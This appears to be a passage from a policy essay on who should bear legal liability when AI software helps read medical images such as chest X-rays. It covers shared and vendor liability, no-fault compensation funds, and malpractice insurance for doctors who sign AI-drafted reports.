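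Radiologists disagree about who should be legally responsible for a bad outcome from AI. In a survey of 675 members of the European Society of Radiology, cited by Parikh and Lexa (2026) in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* also found no consensus in surveys from several countries.

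Holding only the signer responsible is simple, but it puts the cost on the person with the least money. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that people consistently see doctors as more liable than vendors, health systems or regulators. They argue that because the human operator seems to control the technology, "responsibility unduly shifts" to that person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

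The opposing argument is that if everyone shares responsibility, nobody may act. A doctor who expects the vendor to pay for a mistake has less reason to check the area behind the heart on a chest X-ray. *Beyond the algorithm* supports shared accountability but warns that even calling AI an "assistant" may weaken professional accountability, because the word suggests that the software could take some of the blame. It recommends writing down who is responsible for what and keeping logs that show whether they did it.

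That remedy answers most of the objection, because sharing responsibility weakens care when the shares are vague. If the signer answers for looking at the image, the hospital for the workload and the audit, and the vendor for the software's stated accuracy, each has a duty that nobody else can perform. Patients could still lose out if they had to work out each party's share before anyone paid them. A fairer rule would make the hospital pay first and let it recover money from the vendor or others.

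The Royal College of Radiologists' options for Britain include making the manufacturer solely liable for autonomous use, or jointly liable with the hospital or the government. Sole liability makes sense when the software releases normal reports unsigned, because the manufacturer has taken over the reading and no signer could have caught the error. The hospital should still answer for what it controls, such as sending children's X-rays to software approved only for adults.

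Strict rules for vendors could also raise prices or drive products out of poor countries. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* argues against exporting rich countries' liability standards unchanged, because the cost could reduce access to useful tools where doctors are scarcest. It also warns that developers could deploy risky products where oversight is weakest and leave patients to bear the harm. A ministry could reduce both risks by requiring vendors to insure each product they sell. Insurance costs less than defending lawsuits, and the requirement would exclude companies that no insurer will cover.

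A no-fault fund would pay injured patients without anyone having to establish who was to blame. New Zealand has such a scheme for injuries caused by treatment, which can include a failure to diagnose. During the Covid-19 pandemic, an international programme funded by a small charge on each dose compensated people in 92 poorer countries for serious vaccine injuries. A similar charge on AI-read images is possible, but it would provide little for each injured patient. If a country's hospitals used AI to read a million X-rays a year, a charge of five rupees each would raise 5 million rupees. If one X-ray in 10,000 led to a serious injury, each of the 100 patients would receive 50,000 rupees before administrative costs.

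That would pay for a CT scan and some treatment, but would not replace a lost income. Deciding who qualifies would be harder than for vaccines, because someone would have to judge whether the nodule was visible and whether earlier treatment would have helped. A fund would still reach patients who could never afford a lawyer. It would have to report errors to regulators and medical councils, or hospitals and vendors would have less reason to prevent them.

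Doctors may eventually face liability for not using AI. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* discusses the argument that once a tool becomes standard, a doctor could be negligent for leaving it switched off. The college wants Britain's national discussion of liability to cover this too. A hospital that cannot afford the software should have a good defence under the reasoning in Jacob Mathew, but one that owns it and lets the licence lapse may not.

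### What insurers advise and what to ask them

Hitzeroth advises clinicians not to treat AI as a senior colleague. He wants hospital policies to state how to handle disagreements with the software. Training should cover the tool's decision thresholds as well as its general limits. A nervous doctor might draw the opposite lesson from the mock juries and agree with every flag. Hitzeroth's advice is better for patients, provided that medical officers refer images they are unsure about.

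Virtual Radiologic, an American remote reporting company, reduces the risk in another way, by running AI only after the radiologist has signed the report, as Carey describes. If the software and the report disagree on a critical finding, a second radiologist decides whether to return the case, and the original radiologist decides whether to correct the report. This keeps the first reading independent of the AI and may catch a serious miss in time to treat the patient. A small hospital could do the same with a remote radiologist as the second reader, but it would have to respond to every alert, because an ignored warning would be more damaging as evidence than the absence of one.

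The company's chief medical officer estimates that the average American radiologist faces a malpractice claim once every 100,000 examinations, or about once every seven years. A medical officer who signs 60 reports a day, 300 days a year, would reach 100,000 reports in about five and a half years. Claims are probably rarer in most poorer countries, but a single claim could ruin a doctor who has no malpractice cover.

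Signers should ask their insurer, in writing, whether their policy covers AI-drafted reports in a hospital without a radiologist. Some policies exclude work outside the doctor's training or registration. A remote signer should check that the policy applies in the patient's country. A state employer may pay compensation to patients but not pay for the doctor's lawyer at a council hearing.

Many insurance policies pay only for claims made while the policy is in force. A junior doctor who signs the man's report, leaves after a year and cancels the policy may have no cover when the man sues a year later. The doctor needs a policy that covers all work done during its term, or an extension that covers claims made after it ends. Hospitals that rely on doctors with short contracts should pay for that extension.
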